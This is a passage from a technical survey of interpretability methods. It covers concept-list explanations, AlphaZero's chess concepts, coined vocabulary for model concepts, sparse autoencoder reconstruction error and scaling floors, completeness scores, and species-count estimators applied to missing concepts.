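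The third limit is that somebody still has to guess which concepts to put on the list of phrases. Moayeri and colleagues also tried to avoid a list by having the language model GPT-2, guided by CLIP, write one word for each vector. People judged the word relevant to the right class in 92% to 95% of cases. This is encouraging, but each vector stood for a known ImageNet class, and a relevant word may omit most of what a vector represents. Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into free text and back, also need no list.

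### A list written by language models

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, point out another problem with Text-to-Concept. It describes everything prominent in a picture, including things that didn't affect the classifier's answer. For a picture that the classifier recognised as a cat, it returned "cushions".

Their method, TEXTER, first uses an SAE to find the six latents that contributed most to the answer. It then generates a picture that activates these latents as strongly as possible, and passes this picture, instead of the original, through the same kind of map to CLIP. For the cat, the result was "whisker spots".

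TEXTER chooses its phrases from a list of about 130 for each predicted class. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes 100 of them from the class name alone, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images, writes 30 from the picture. The instructions ask for phrases of one to three words, covering both the object and its surroundings.

The list therefore contains only phrases that two other models generate as likely to matter for that class. If a classifier recognised a breed of dog by a photographer's watermark, GPT-3.5 would be unlikely to produce a phrase about watermarks, and Qwen might omit a faint one. The explanation would then be the nearest dog-related phrase. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that TEXTER can't retrieve a concept missing from the list. They suggest that uniformly low similarities may indicate a missing concept, which is a useful check but wouldn't help if a wrong phrase happened to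 score well.

Tests of TEXTER also suggest that much of its performance comes from the phrase list itself. One test started with a blank picture, gradually added the regions that matched the chosen phrases, and measured the classifier's score for the class. Across five classifiers, TEXTER's phrases scored 0.41 to 0.55, while phrases picked from the list at random scored 0.38 to 0.51. TEXTER did better than random choice on every classifier, but by no more than about 0.04. A phrase written for the right class will often match a relevant part of the picture, whether or not the classifier uses the concept the phrase describes.

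### Chess concepts that people already had

The image models above learned from pictures that people took, and often from labels that people chose, so they might end up with human concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it had human chess concepts anyway.

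Each concept was a function that computes a number from a chess position. Many came from the chess program Stockfish 8, which scores king safety, threats, piece mobility and other features separately. The researchers added 116 narrower concepts, such as forks, pins and pawn-structure features.

The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and trained a sparse linear probe for each concept, at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training. They trained most probes on 100,000 positions. For comparison, they also trained some probes on the board itself, without the network, and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

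Probes predicted many concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's activations than from the board, so the network must compute something related to them. A second training run gave very similar results. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the human concepts. Early in training, the evaluation depended mainly on the pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important much later.

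The probes tended to recover the concepts only partly, though. AlphaZero's version of king safety may differ from Stockfish's, or AlphaZero may represent the concept in a way that a sparse linear probe can't fully capture.

Even perfect scores on every concept would not have shown that the list was complete. In a first attempt to look beyond the list, McGrath and colleagues split the activations into factors without using any human concepts, and found some factors related to the choice of move.

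### Chess concepts that were new to grandmasters

Two years later, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They looked for a vector v at one layer with the smallest possible sum of absolute values,

minimise |v₁| + … + |v_d|

subject to constraints that define the concept. Some concepts applied to a single position, while others applied to a sequence of positions and could explain a plan. To find plans, the researchers used both the network and the search that AlphaZero runs before choosing a move.

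Two filters narrowed the candidates. The first compared AlphaZero's activations on its own games with those on human games, and kept a vector only if it contained information specific to AlphaZero's games. The human games covered a wider range of positions, so a lack of variety in them doesn't explain the difference. The second filter tested whether another AI system without the concept could learn it and use it to choose moves.

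The researchers then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of the game. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the players found its moves more often than before. In one position where most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook, AlphaZero moved its queen to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board.

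A comparison of four players before and after studying can't show whether they learned a concept or just got used to AlphaZero's style. Calling the concepts "new" could also mislead. The filter identifies what is unusual about AlphaZero's games, and Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that went against traditional principles. A standard list might contain all of those ideas and still miss the combination, like the dictionary that splits one concept between two entries.

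The study is nevertheless good evidence that a human concept list can miss something useful. The earlier probes worked well for many concepts, but the same system also had strategies that its strongest human opponents could learn from. The search may have missed other such strategies, because it assumes that each concept lies along a single direction.

### Whether explanations need new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) use the chess study to argue that longer lists of human words are not enough. They think that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that this difference is likely to grow as machines become more capable. They propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to understand.

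Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector that represents it. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the word with a preferred response and a rejected one. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

They tried this with three words on Google's Gemma. The first was for keeping to a requested length. Gemma never complied on the test prompts when asked in ordinary English for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, but it complied much more often with the new word.

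The second word was for variety. The researchers tested it by having Gemma guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9. Gemma guessed 5 and 7 so often that even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number. Random guessing would reach 69% after 10 guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

The third word stood for Gemma's own idea of a good response. The researchers had Gemma rate several of its responses to each prompt, then trained the word on the best and worst. When asked for an "extremely good" answer, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma gave responses that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, again with the new word, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often the responses it rated lowest.

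Hewitt and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that existing words are enough because people can combine them into longer descriptions. An explanation has to end in words its reader knows. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are awkward to use and hard to combine. Without the word "house", for example, people would need a long phrase every time they mentioned a house, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

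Hewitt and colleagues' experiments offer some support to both sides. The words for length and variety gave people better control of the model, but neither taught them a concept they lacked. The third word did reveal that Gemma favors effusive answers and disfavors refusals, a finding the researchers reported in ordinary English. They acknowledge that having a word for a concept is not the same as understanding it.

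The grandmasters learned from example positions, which shows that explanations don't always have to be put into words. But they were already among the best players in the world, and most people who read an explanation of a model won't have comparable expertise.

A new word could still help people avoid mistaking a network's concept for a human one. Researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues argue that this name encourages people to assume the neuron matches human sentiment, while a distinct name would remind them to look for differences. An analyst could use such a name alongside a description in familiar words, and record the cases where the neuron's behavior doesn't fit the description.

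## Measuring what a dictionary leaves out of the activations

A concept missing from a human-written list stays hidden until somebody thinks of it. With a learned dictionary, an analyst can also examine the reconstruction error e, which anyone with access to the model can compute for each token. Summarising the error without hiding rare failures, and working out what it consists of, are harder than computing it.

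### Rare concepts in an average

Suppose that a concept occurs on 1 token in 10,000, and that its absence from the dictionary costs 20% of the variance on those tokens. If their variance is otherwise ordinary, the overall FVU rises by

0.0001 × 0.20 = 0.00002

If a dictionary lacks a concept that occurs on about one token in 10,000, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) might rise from 0.25 to 0.45 on those tokens but only from 0.25 to 0.25002 over all the text. Two samples of the same kind of text could easily differ by more than 0.00002. An analyst who cares about a particular concept should therefore measure the error on text that contains it. A million tokens of general text would include only about 100 examples, so the analyst usually has to collect such text on purpose.

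An average over directions can be just as misleading as an average over tokens. Some models have a few extremely large activation values, so most of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

FVU = w × (FVU along it) + (1 − w) × (FVU everywhere else)

SAEs reconstruct this component almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the first component. These figures are consistent because the other directions together hold only about 1/890 of the total variance. The two kinds of dilution also multiply, so if missing the concept above leaves another 20% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, Qwen's overall FVU rises by about 0.00000002.

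Leaving out the first token of each text solves the problem for Llama 3.1 8B, where the first component's share falls from 97% to 3%. It doesn't help much with Qwen, where the share stays at 99.7%. It is safer to report the error outside the first component separately. For the public SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, this error is about 2.1 times the overall FVU.

### The effect on the model's output

Loss recovered measures how much the error harms the model's predictions, but the score depends on the baseline. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 and rises to 2.3 when an SAE's reconstructions replace the activations. If replacing the activations with zeros gives a loss of 12, the SAE recovers (12 − 2.3)/(12 − 2.0), or 97%. If replacing them with their average gives a loss of 5, the same SAE recovers only 90%.

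*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses zeros as its baseline. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that this baseline also makes it hard to compare SAEs from different parts of a model. Zeroing everything that one layer passes to the next should raise the loss far more than zeroing the output of a single attention layer. An SAE for everything passed between layers can therefore score higher than one for an attention layer's output, even if it raises the loss by more. The paper recommends recording the raw losses with and without the SAE.

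Gao and colleagues avoid the baseline by comparing the altered GPT-4 with a model trained with less compute. This is easier to interpret, but it requires a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, which few people outside the developer have. Two models with equal losses may also have different abilities, because they may fail on different tokens. The loss is still an average, so if a missing concept raises the loss by 3 on 1 token in 10,000, the average rises by only 0.0003. An analyst interested in refusals would learn more by checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests when it runs on the reconstructions.

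A small part of an activation can account for most of its effect on the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues review an experiment that split the vectors for various concepts into two parts, one of which held 6% to 7% of the variance. When the experimenters replaced this small part with another concept's, that concept entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the large part. The models were proprietary and Shi and colleagues found no replication, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Conversely, in another study they review, an SAE used 593 latents for a high-variance direction that had no effect on the output after the first token.

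Researchers can also trace how latents in different layers influence one another and measure how much of that influence passes through the errors. For an 18-layer model and a dictionary of 10 million latents, 39% of the influence passed through them. This is a share of influence, not variance, so it can't be compared with an FVU.

### Predicting the error from the activation

The part of the activations that SAEs fail to explain is sometimes called dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it by finding the linear map that best predicts the error from the original activation:

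e ≈ Bx + c

They call the predicted part, Bx + c, the linear error, and the rest the nonlinear error.

The toy dictionary with entries for only the first two of three axes shows why this split is useful. With the best weights, its error on any activation is (0, 0, x₃), which a linear map can predict perfectly. An encoder threshold, by contrast, makes a latent's contribution drop abruptly to zero below a certain strength, and a linear map can't reproduce that jump. A large linearly predictable error therefore suggests that the dictionary is missing whole directions.

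Engels and colleagues examined 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The maps predicted about half of the error vector, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. Separate maps that predicted only the squared length of the error did much better, which the researchers summarise as over 90%, with a range of 70% to 95%.

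These percentages are R² values. The value for the vector is an average over its coordinates, so a coordinate with a tiny error counts as much as one with a large error. Shi and colleagues point out that "half" may therefore not mean half of the total squared error.

Gemma Scope's SAEs produce reconstructions about 10% shorter than the activations, but this can't explain all of the predicted error. An error caused only by shortening would point in the same direction as the activation, and the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with it. The token's identity wasn't the main reason either, since the activation predicted the size of the error much better than the token's identity did, except in the first few layers.

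Larger SAEs mostly had high errors in the same contexts as smaller ones. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted a large SAE's squared error on each token quite well by multiplying a small SAE's error by a constant. A wider dictionary borrowed from the same collection should have smaller errors overall, but its largest errors will probably be on the same passages.

Larger dictionaries mainly reduced the linear error. At the middle layers, for a fixed L0, the nonlinear error stayed about the same over a wide range of dictionary sizes. We would expect this if missing directions cause much of the linear error, since a larger dictionary has room for more directions. The medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues fit the same pattern, with errors that were harder to predict linearly than Gemma Scope's.

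### Whether the error is noise

Much of the error is systematic, because a map can predict it from the activation, so an analyst shouldn't dismiss it as leftover noise.

However, error can be predictable without containing missing concepts. If an SAE made every reconstruction exactly 10% too short, its error would be 0.1x, a linear function of the activation x. The activations may also contain a dense, unstructured component that no small set of latents can describe. This component would end up in the error, and a linear map could still predict it.

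Engels and colleagues therefore propose that the error has three sources:

e = (features without a latent) + (dense component) + (mistakes made by the SAE)

They suspect that the linear error comes mostly from the first two and the nonlinear error mostly from the third. To test this, they treated an SAE's reconstructions, whose directions were all known, as real activations and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense component and of the SAE's mistakes had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added. But the method failed on activations built from random directions, so it may depend on unidentified properties of the directions.

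The researchers also trained one new SAE on the linear part of an SAE's error and another on the nonlinear part. The SAE trained on the linear part had an FVU of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the other, and its labels were about 5 percentage points more accurate. This supports the idea that the linear part contains more features that a dictionary could learn, but the gap is small. The other SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear part, so that part also has a good deal of structure.

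The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved them roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Improving the encoding, by keeping the directions and searching for better weights for each activation, reduced total FVU by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

Engels and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAE errors harmed predictions more than random changes of the same length to the model's activations. This gap disappeared in later work, where the changes pointed from one real activation toward another. SAE errors thus seem to affect the model as realistic changes to its activations do, which is another reason not to treat them as noise.

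### Extrapolating to larger dictionaries

If missing directions cause much of the error, a larger dictionary should remove it. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their errors. For a fixed number of active latents, it has the form

error = A n^(−a) + B

where n is the number of latents. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second, B, is a floor that stays the same.

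With 50 active latents, their coefficients give A = 1.68, a = 0.18 and B = 0.19. Engels and colleagues fitted the same form to SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of about 60, and obtained 2.71, 0.32 and 0.19. The two formulas give these errors, as shares of the variance:

| Latents | GPT-4 | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 1 million | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1 billion | 0.23 | 0.19 |
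| Unlimited | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The similar floors may be a coincidence, because the models, SAE designs and treatment of the activations all differ.

The last two rows go far beyond any SAE in either study. Shi and colleagues caution that the floor is a constant in a fitted curve, not a proven limit. It can't be a strict limit on every dictionary, because the infinitely wide dictionary that Gao and colleagues describe has no error. The floor is better read as a sign that the error starts to fall more slowly at sizes people can train.

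Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could cause this. When they trained SAEs on random noise, the exponent a was about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for activations from GPT-2. With those exponents, a dictionary ten times larger would cut the error by 9% on noise and 45% on the activations. The error from a noisy component would therefore look almost constant over any practical range of dictionary sizes.

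### Curved features

Features with more than one dimension can slow the improvement even when there is no noise. Suppose a feature is a circle, like the one for the days of the week, with activations spread evenly around it, and only one latent can be active at a time. Four evenly spaced latents, each covering a quarter of the circle, leave 18% of the squared length unexplained. Eight leave 5%, and 24 leave 0.6%. Adding latents keeps reducing the error, so training may keep adding them to a single feature. If two latents can be active together, four are enough for a perfect reconstruction, one for each end of each axis.

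Researchers call a curved feature of this kind a manifold, and say that narrow latents tile it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds many such manifolds in a language model and reports that SAEs tile them unevenly, with more latents than necessary covering some ranges of a concept. An SAE can reconstruct the activations well even though no single latent represents the whole concept.

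Tiling could also use up latents that rarer concepts need. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as a choice of how many of the N latents to give each feature. It assumes that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that giving a feature n latents reduces its loss to n^(−β). Features soon become rare down the ranking if α is large, and a feature's loss keeps falling slowly as it gets more latents if β is small.

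If α is smaller than β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the number of features covered grows as dictionary size to the power 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger covers only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents still covered just 3 million features. The size of such a dictionary would be a very misleading guide to how rare a concept it could include.

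It isn't clear that real SAEs behave this way. SAEs trained on artificial hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions did have a β of about 0.05. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature were stronger on some tokens than others, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. Michaud and colleagues think this is the strongest argument that manifolds are harmless in practice. They also found few nearly identical directions among the Gemma Scope latents they examined, whereas heavy tiling of a simple manifold should produce many. They leave the question open because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a model's features.

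### Fits to 844 SAEs

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of the activations' geometry in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they fitted the rate at which the error falls as the dictionary grows. They also estimated the activations' intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which nearby activations vary) and their curvature. They estimated curvature by checking how much worse a flat approximation fits a large neighbourhood than a small one.

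More curved layers improved more slowly with dictionary size. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in this rate between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Neighbouring layers tend to be similar, which can make such a fit look better than it is, so the researchers also predicted whole blocks of layers left out of the fit. Predictions from curvature and intrinsic dimension together had an R² of 0.83 for the 2B model and 0.96 for the 9B model. No formula based only on a layer's position did as well.

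Most layers have SAEs of only two sizes, which is too few to estimate a floor. The researchers could estimate one at three layers in each model, and the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. In the 2B model, the exponent a fell from 0.23 to 0.12 across the three layers when the formula had no floor, but stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 when it had one. SAEs on the more curved layers therefore seem to improve slowly with size mainly because their floors are higher. But six layers are weak evidence for a general rule.

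Curvature and intrinsic dimension usually rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues created 150 artificial manifolds in which they varied independently. They trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents on each. These are the shares of variation that each property explained by itself, for manifolds with at least seven dimensions:

| Property | Rate of improvement | Error at the largest size |
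|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 82% | 23% |
| Curvature | 9% | 51% |

The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. A few active latents span a flat region. A curved manifold bends away from that region, leaving an error even when the latents' directions fit well locally. The experiment shows that curvature can cause a persistent error at the dictionary sizes tested, but not that the error would remain in a much larger dictionary.

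Some of Gemma's floor may also come from too little training. The Gemma Scope SAEs with about a million latents were trained on 16 billion tokens, but the growth rate that Gao and colleagues measured implies that they needed about 60 billion. Undertrained large SAEs have higher errors than fully trained ones would, which flattens the curve and raises the fitted floor. The artificial experiment avoids this problem because every SAE followed the same stopping rule.

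The averages also leave out the 5% of tokens with the largest relative errors and the 5% with the smallest. This keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the fit, but it could completely remove a rare concept that the SAEs reconstruct badly.

### Floors and missing concepts

Even an exact floor would not show how many concepts are missing, because it measures variance. In the earlier example, each missing concept added 0.00002 to the FVU, so a floor of 0.19 would require 9,500 of them. But a single dense component could produce the same floor with no concepts missing.

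The floor also describes a dictionary of unlimited size, while the analyst's borrowed one is finite. A concept too rare for 16,384 latents might have its own latent in a larger SAE, so its variance would belong to the term that shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the formula for GPT-4, that term contributes 0.29 to the total error of 0.48 with 16,384 latents.

The total error doesn't measure how many concepts are missing either. In one artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, all 3,200 known directions were equally common. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, which would look reasonable on a real model, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match in its dictionary. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them in the same test, so the directions were recoverable.

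## Estimating how many concepts are missing

The size of the remainder doesn't show how many concepts are missing, and neither does the floor it seems to approach in larger dictionaries. Researchers have instead tested whether a set of concepts is enough to reproduce the model's answers, or searched the dictionary for concepts they already know the model has. Statistical methods for estimating how many species a survey has missed might also be adapted to concepts.

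### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how well a set of concepts can replace the activations. They multiply each activation by the concepts' directions and set small results to zero, which gives a list of concept scores. They then train a map that turns the scores back into an activation, run the rest of the model on it, and compare the accuracies:

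completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance accuracy) / (model's accuracy − chance accuracy)

Suppose a classifier with ten equally common classes is right 90% of the time, but 74% of the time when it has only the concept scores. Chance accuracy is 10%, so completeness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.80.

A set with a completeness score of 0.8 may not contain 80% of the model's concepts. Yeh and colleagues describe a model in which each concept is present half of the time and the answer depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. If the set has 19 of the model's 20 concepts, they predict the answer no better than chance, so completeness is 0. A set can also score 1 while lacking a concept, for example if another concept in the set always accompanies the missing one.

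The researchers also used the score to find concepts, by training directions to maximize it while keeping each one easy to interpret. They tested this on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the correct labels. People who looked at the images closest to each direction could identify all five shapes. With four other methods, they identified 2.75 to 3.9 on average.

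For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. If chance is 50%, the concept scores alone gave an accuracy of about 89%. One concept covered direct criticism and another strong praise. Adding typical phrases of criticism to the test reviews lowered the network's average score from 0.516 to 0.103, and adding praise raised it to 0.678, so the network responds to these concepts. But it only has to choose between two answers, so it could also represent actors, genres and much else without affecting the completeness score.

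### What the map can recover

The definition allows any map from concept scores to activations, and Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with 500 hidden units. A map this flexible can use information that the concepts' names don't describe.

Suppose that zebras usually score 0.80 on "stripes" and tigers 0.85, because the direction for stripes also picks up a little of something else. A person reading the explanation would see only that both animals have stripes. The map could learn that 0.85 means a tiger, and the completeness score would rise as if "stripes" distinguished the two. If there are as many independent concept directions as dimensions, and no small scores are set to zero, the scores determine the activation exactly, even if the directions are random. A fairer test would use a simpler map, or compare the result with what the same number of random directions achieves.

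The score also uses the true labels, so a set of concepts could match the model's accuracy while making different mistakes. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, replace the labels with the model's own answers. They show that, for a single concept that is either present or absent, the best possible accuracy then needs no trained map. If 20% of pictures have stripes, and the model answers "zebra" for 90% of those and 5% of the rest, the concept recovers

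0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.94

of the answers. Feng and colleagues point out that this measures whether a concept is sufficient to predict the answer, not whether it is necessary. "Grassland" would do just as well as "stripes" if it accompanied the same answers, even if the model ignored grass.

### A bound from the reconstruction error

A dictionary with a decoder allows a more direct guarantee. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that

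completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

Each error is the square root of an average squared distance. The reconstruction error compares activations with their reconstructions, and the fidelity error compares the model's outputs before and after the reconstructions replace the activations. The completeness error is the smallest error any function could have when predicting the model's original outputs from the concept values. The decoder followed by the rest of the model is one such function, so the completeness error can't exceed the fidelity error.

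The constant L is the largest factor by which the rest of the model can magnify a difference between two activations. If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.5, the completeness error is at most 1. The proof requires L to be finite. For a deep network, multiplying the layers' individual limits gives a valid L, but it may be far too large to be useful.

The bound holds no matter how the dictionary was trained, so it also covers a borrowed SAE, as long as the analyst measures the reconstruction error on the new model and text. It doesn't cover methods such as TCAV, which have directions for concepts but no decoder.

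Kůr and colleagues checked the bound on an image classifier, using five concept-finding methods and sets of 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier. The reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions that hardly affected the output, whereas L is based on the most sensitive direction. A large reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a set of concepts is incomplete. The researchers also trained more flexible functions on the concept values, but this reduced the output error by at most about 9%.

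A low bound is more informative, but it is an average over inputs, so like the FVU it can be low even when a rare concept is missing. The bound also doesn't depend on what the entries mean. Individual neurons have a completeness error of zero, for example, even though examining them can miss a feature such as the one for Arabic script. Kůr and colleagues agree that the meaning of concepts needs a separate evaluation.

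### Recall against a known list

Another approach starts with concepts that the model demonstrably has, for example because linear probes detect them, and counts how many have a latent:

recall = listed concepts with a latent / all listed concepts

Counting how many London boroughs have a latent in Claude's dictionary was a test of this kind. The result depends on the criterion for having a latent, and a large dictionary will contain some matches by chance.

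Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, correct for such accidents. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on activations from CLIP and DINOv2, using photographs that people had labelled with 312 attributes of birds or 80 kinds of object. For each concept, they looked for the latents whose activity best matched the labels. One version of the search allowed a single latent, and another chose up to three, adding each one to cover cases that the others had missed. They averaged the F1 scores over all concepts and subtracted the average for an untrained SAE:

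adjusted score = average F1 of the trained SAE − average F1 of an untrained SAE

For example, if a trained SAE averages 0.50 and an untrained SAE of the same size averages 0.20, the adjusted score is 0.30. The correction matters because the untrained SAEs' scores rose steadily with dictionary size.

All the SAEs did much worse than linear probes trained on the same activations, so the latents only partly captured the models' information about many concepts. Groups of latents consistently matched the concepts better than single latents did. When the researchers allowed up to 20 latents per concept in one SAE for birds, half of the attributes used five or fewer.

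The adjusted score does not show how many concepts are missing. An average F1 of 0.5 could mean that half of the concepts have perfect latents and the rest have none, or that every concept has a mediocre one. To calculate recall, an analyst would also have to choose the minimum F1 at which a concept counts as found.

A latent can also match a label well without tracking the labeled concept. The latent matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes in general, including one with no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore edited thousands of photographs to change a single attribute or remove one kind of object, and checked whether the matching latents turned on or off as expected. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for birds, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but beyond a fairly small size their latents responded much less reliably to the edits. Recall based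 on labels alone would have overrated the larger dictionaries.

Rare concepts were a problem here too. Very few birds in the collection have purple underparts, and none of the four pictures that most strongly activated the matching latents showed such a bird. These SAEs were trained on the same collections that supplied the test concepts, so a borrowed SAE might miss more concepts.

### Four concepts in a language model

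In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They confirmed with linear probes that the models represent all four. For each value, such as "past tense", they then found the latent whose activity correlated most strongly with it.

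The probes' outputs usually had much higher correlations with the concepts than any single latent did. But a classifier that could use all of an SAE's latents recovered the concepts almost perfectly. It generally took about 10 latents before accuracy stopped improving. The same dictionary could therefore have low recall if each concept must have its own latent and nearly perfect recall if ten latents may share it. (Mueller and colleagues use "completeness" for how far a concept is concentrated in one latent, which is unrelated to the score of Yeh and colleagues.)

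Public SAEs trained on ordinary text found concepts such as tense and sentiment about as well as most SAEs trained on the test sentences themselves, which favours borrowing a dictionary. But these concepts appear in almost any text, so a general dictionary has plenty of examples to learn from. The refusal direction is a harder test, and an SAE trained on the Pile represented it badly.

A latent found for one concept can also affect others. Increasing the best latents of one ReLU SAE for Gemma changed the intended concept, on average, by a quarter as much as it changed the other concepts combined.

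### From listed concepts to unlisted ones

A dictionary's recall on a list of concepts is not evidence of its recall on the model's other concepts. Suppose a dictionary has latents for 80 of 100 listed concepts, and the model represents another 1,000 that nobody has listed. The dictionary lacks 200 of the unlisted concepts if its recall on them is also 80%, but 800 if its recall is only 20%. The list also provides no evidence that there are 1,000 unlisted concepts.

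The first figure would be reasonable if the list were a random sample of the model's concepts, but people list concepts that they can name and find examples of. These are probably more common than the rest, and common concepts are more likely to have latents, so recall on the list may well be higher than recall on all the model's concepts. The bias could also go the other way, because a model might have many common concepts that people wouldn't think to list, such as details of formatting, and a dictionary might cover them well. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of the latents they couldn't match represent low-level or background features of this kind.

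Measuring recall separately for common and rare concepts would help, because the analyst would only have to assume that listed and unlisted concepts of the same frequency are equally likely to have a latent. But the analyst would still need to know how many unlisted concepts exist at each frequency.

### Counting species that nobody has seen

Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey animals, because their records leave out species they haven't seen. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used the number of rarely seen species to estimate how many remained unseen. Efron and Thisted later applied the idea to Shakespeare, treating his known works as a sample and each different word as a species.

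The simplest estimate, the Good–Turing estimator, uses the species seen exactly once in a survey. It estimates the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species by dividing the number of species seen once by the number of animals seen.

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, apply it to a language model's answers. In their example, a model answered the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared only once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning was 3/15, or 0.20. The true chance was 0.21. But such estimates are unstable in small samples. One more meaning seen only once would have raised the estimate to 0.27.

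A text usually contains many concepts, so it is more like a trap that catches several species at once. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, study this case. They estimate how many new features the next sample will contain, on average, as

(number of features seen in exactly one sample) / (number of samples)

If 40 features each appear in exactly one of 1,000 samples, the estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04, new features in the next sample. At that rate, an analyst would find about one new feature in every 25 further samples.

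A calculation shows why this works. If a feature occurs in a share p of samples, the probability that it is absent from the first n samples and present in the next is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that it occurs in exactly one of the first n is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this second probability by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is nearly equal to the first if the feature is rare.

Ayed and colleagues tried the estimator on genetic variants in ten regions of the human genome. With 20 people from the Yoruba population, the estimate was 88 new variants in the next person, with a 95% confidence interval of 65 to 125. With 40 people, the estimate fell to 27. They suggest using such estimates to decide when further sampling is no longer worth the cost.

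The estimate isn't a total. Forty unseen features that each occur in one sample in 1,000 would give 0.04 new features per sample, and so would 40,000 that each occur in one in a million. A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new species a larger survey would find. If the new survey is t times the size of the first, the estimate is

tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ − …

where f₁ is the number of species seen once, f₂ the number seen twice, and so on. Suppose that these numbers are 40, 15, 6 and 2, with no species seen more often. A second survey of the same size should find 40 − 15 + 6 − 2 = 29 new species. For a survey three times as large, the formula gives 120 − 135 + 162 − 162 = −15, which is impossible. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that it can become unstable when t is above 1.

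### Why the estimators don't yet work for dictionaries

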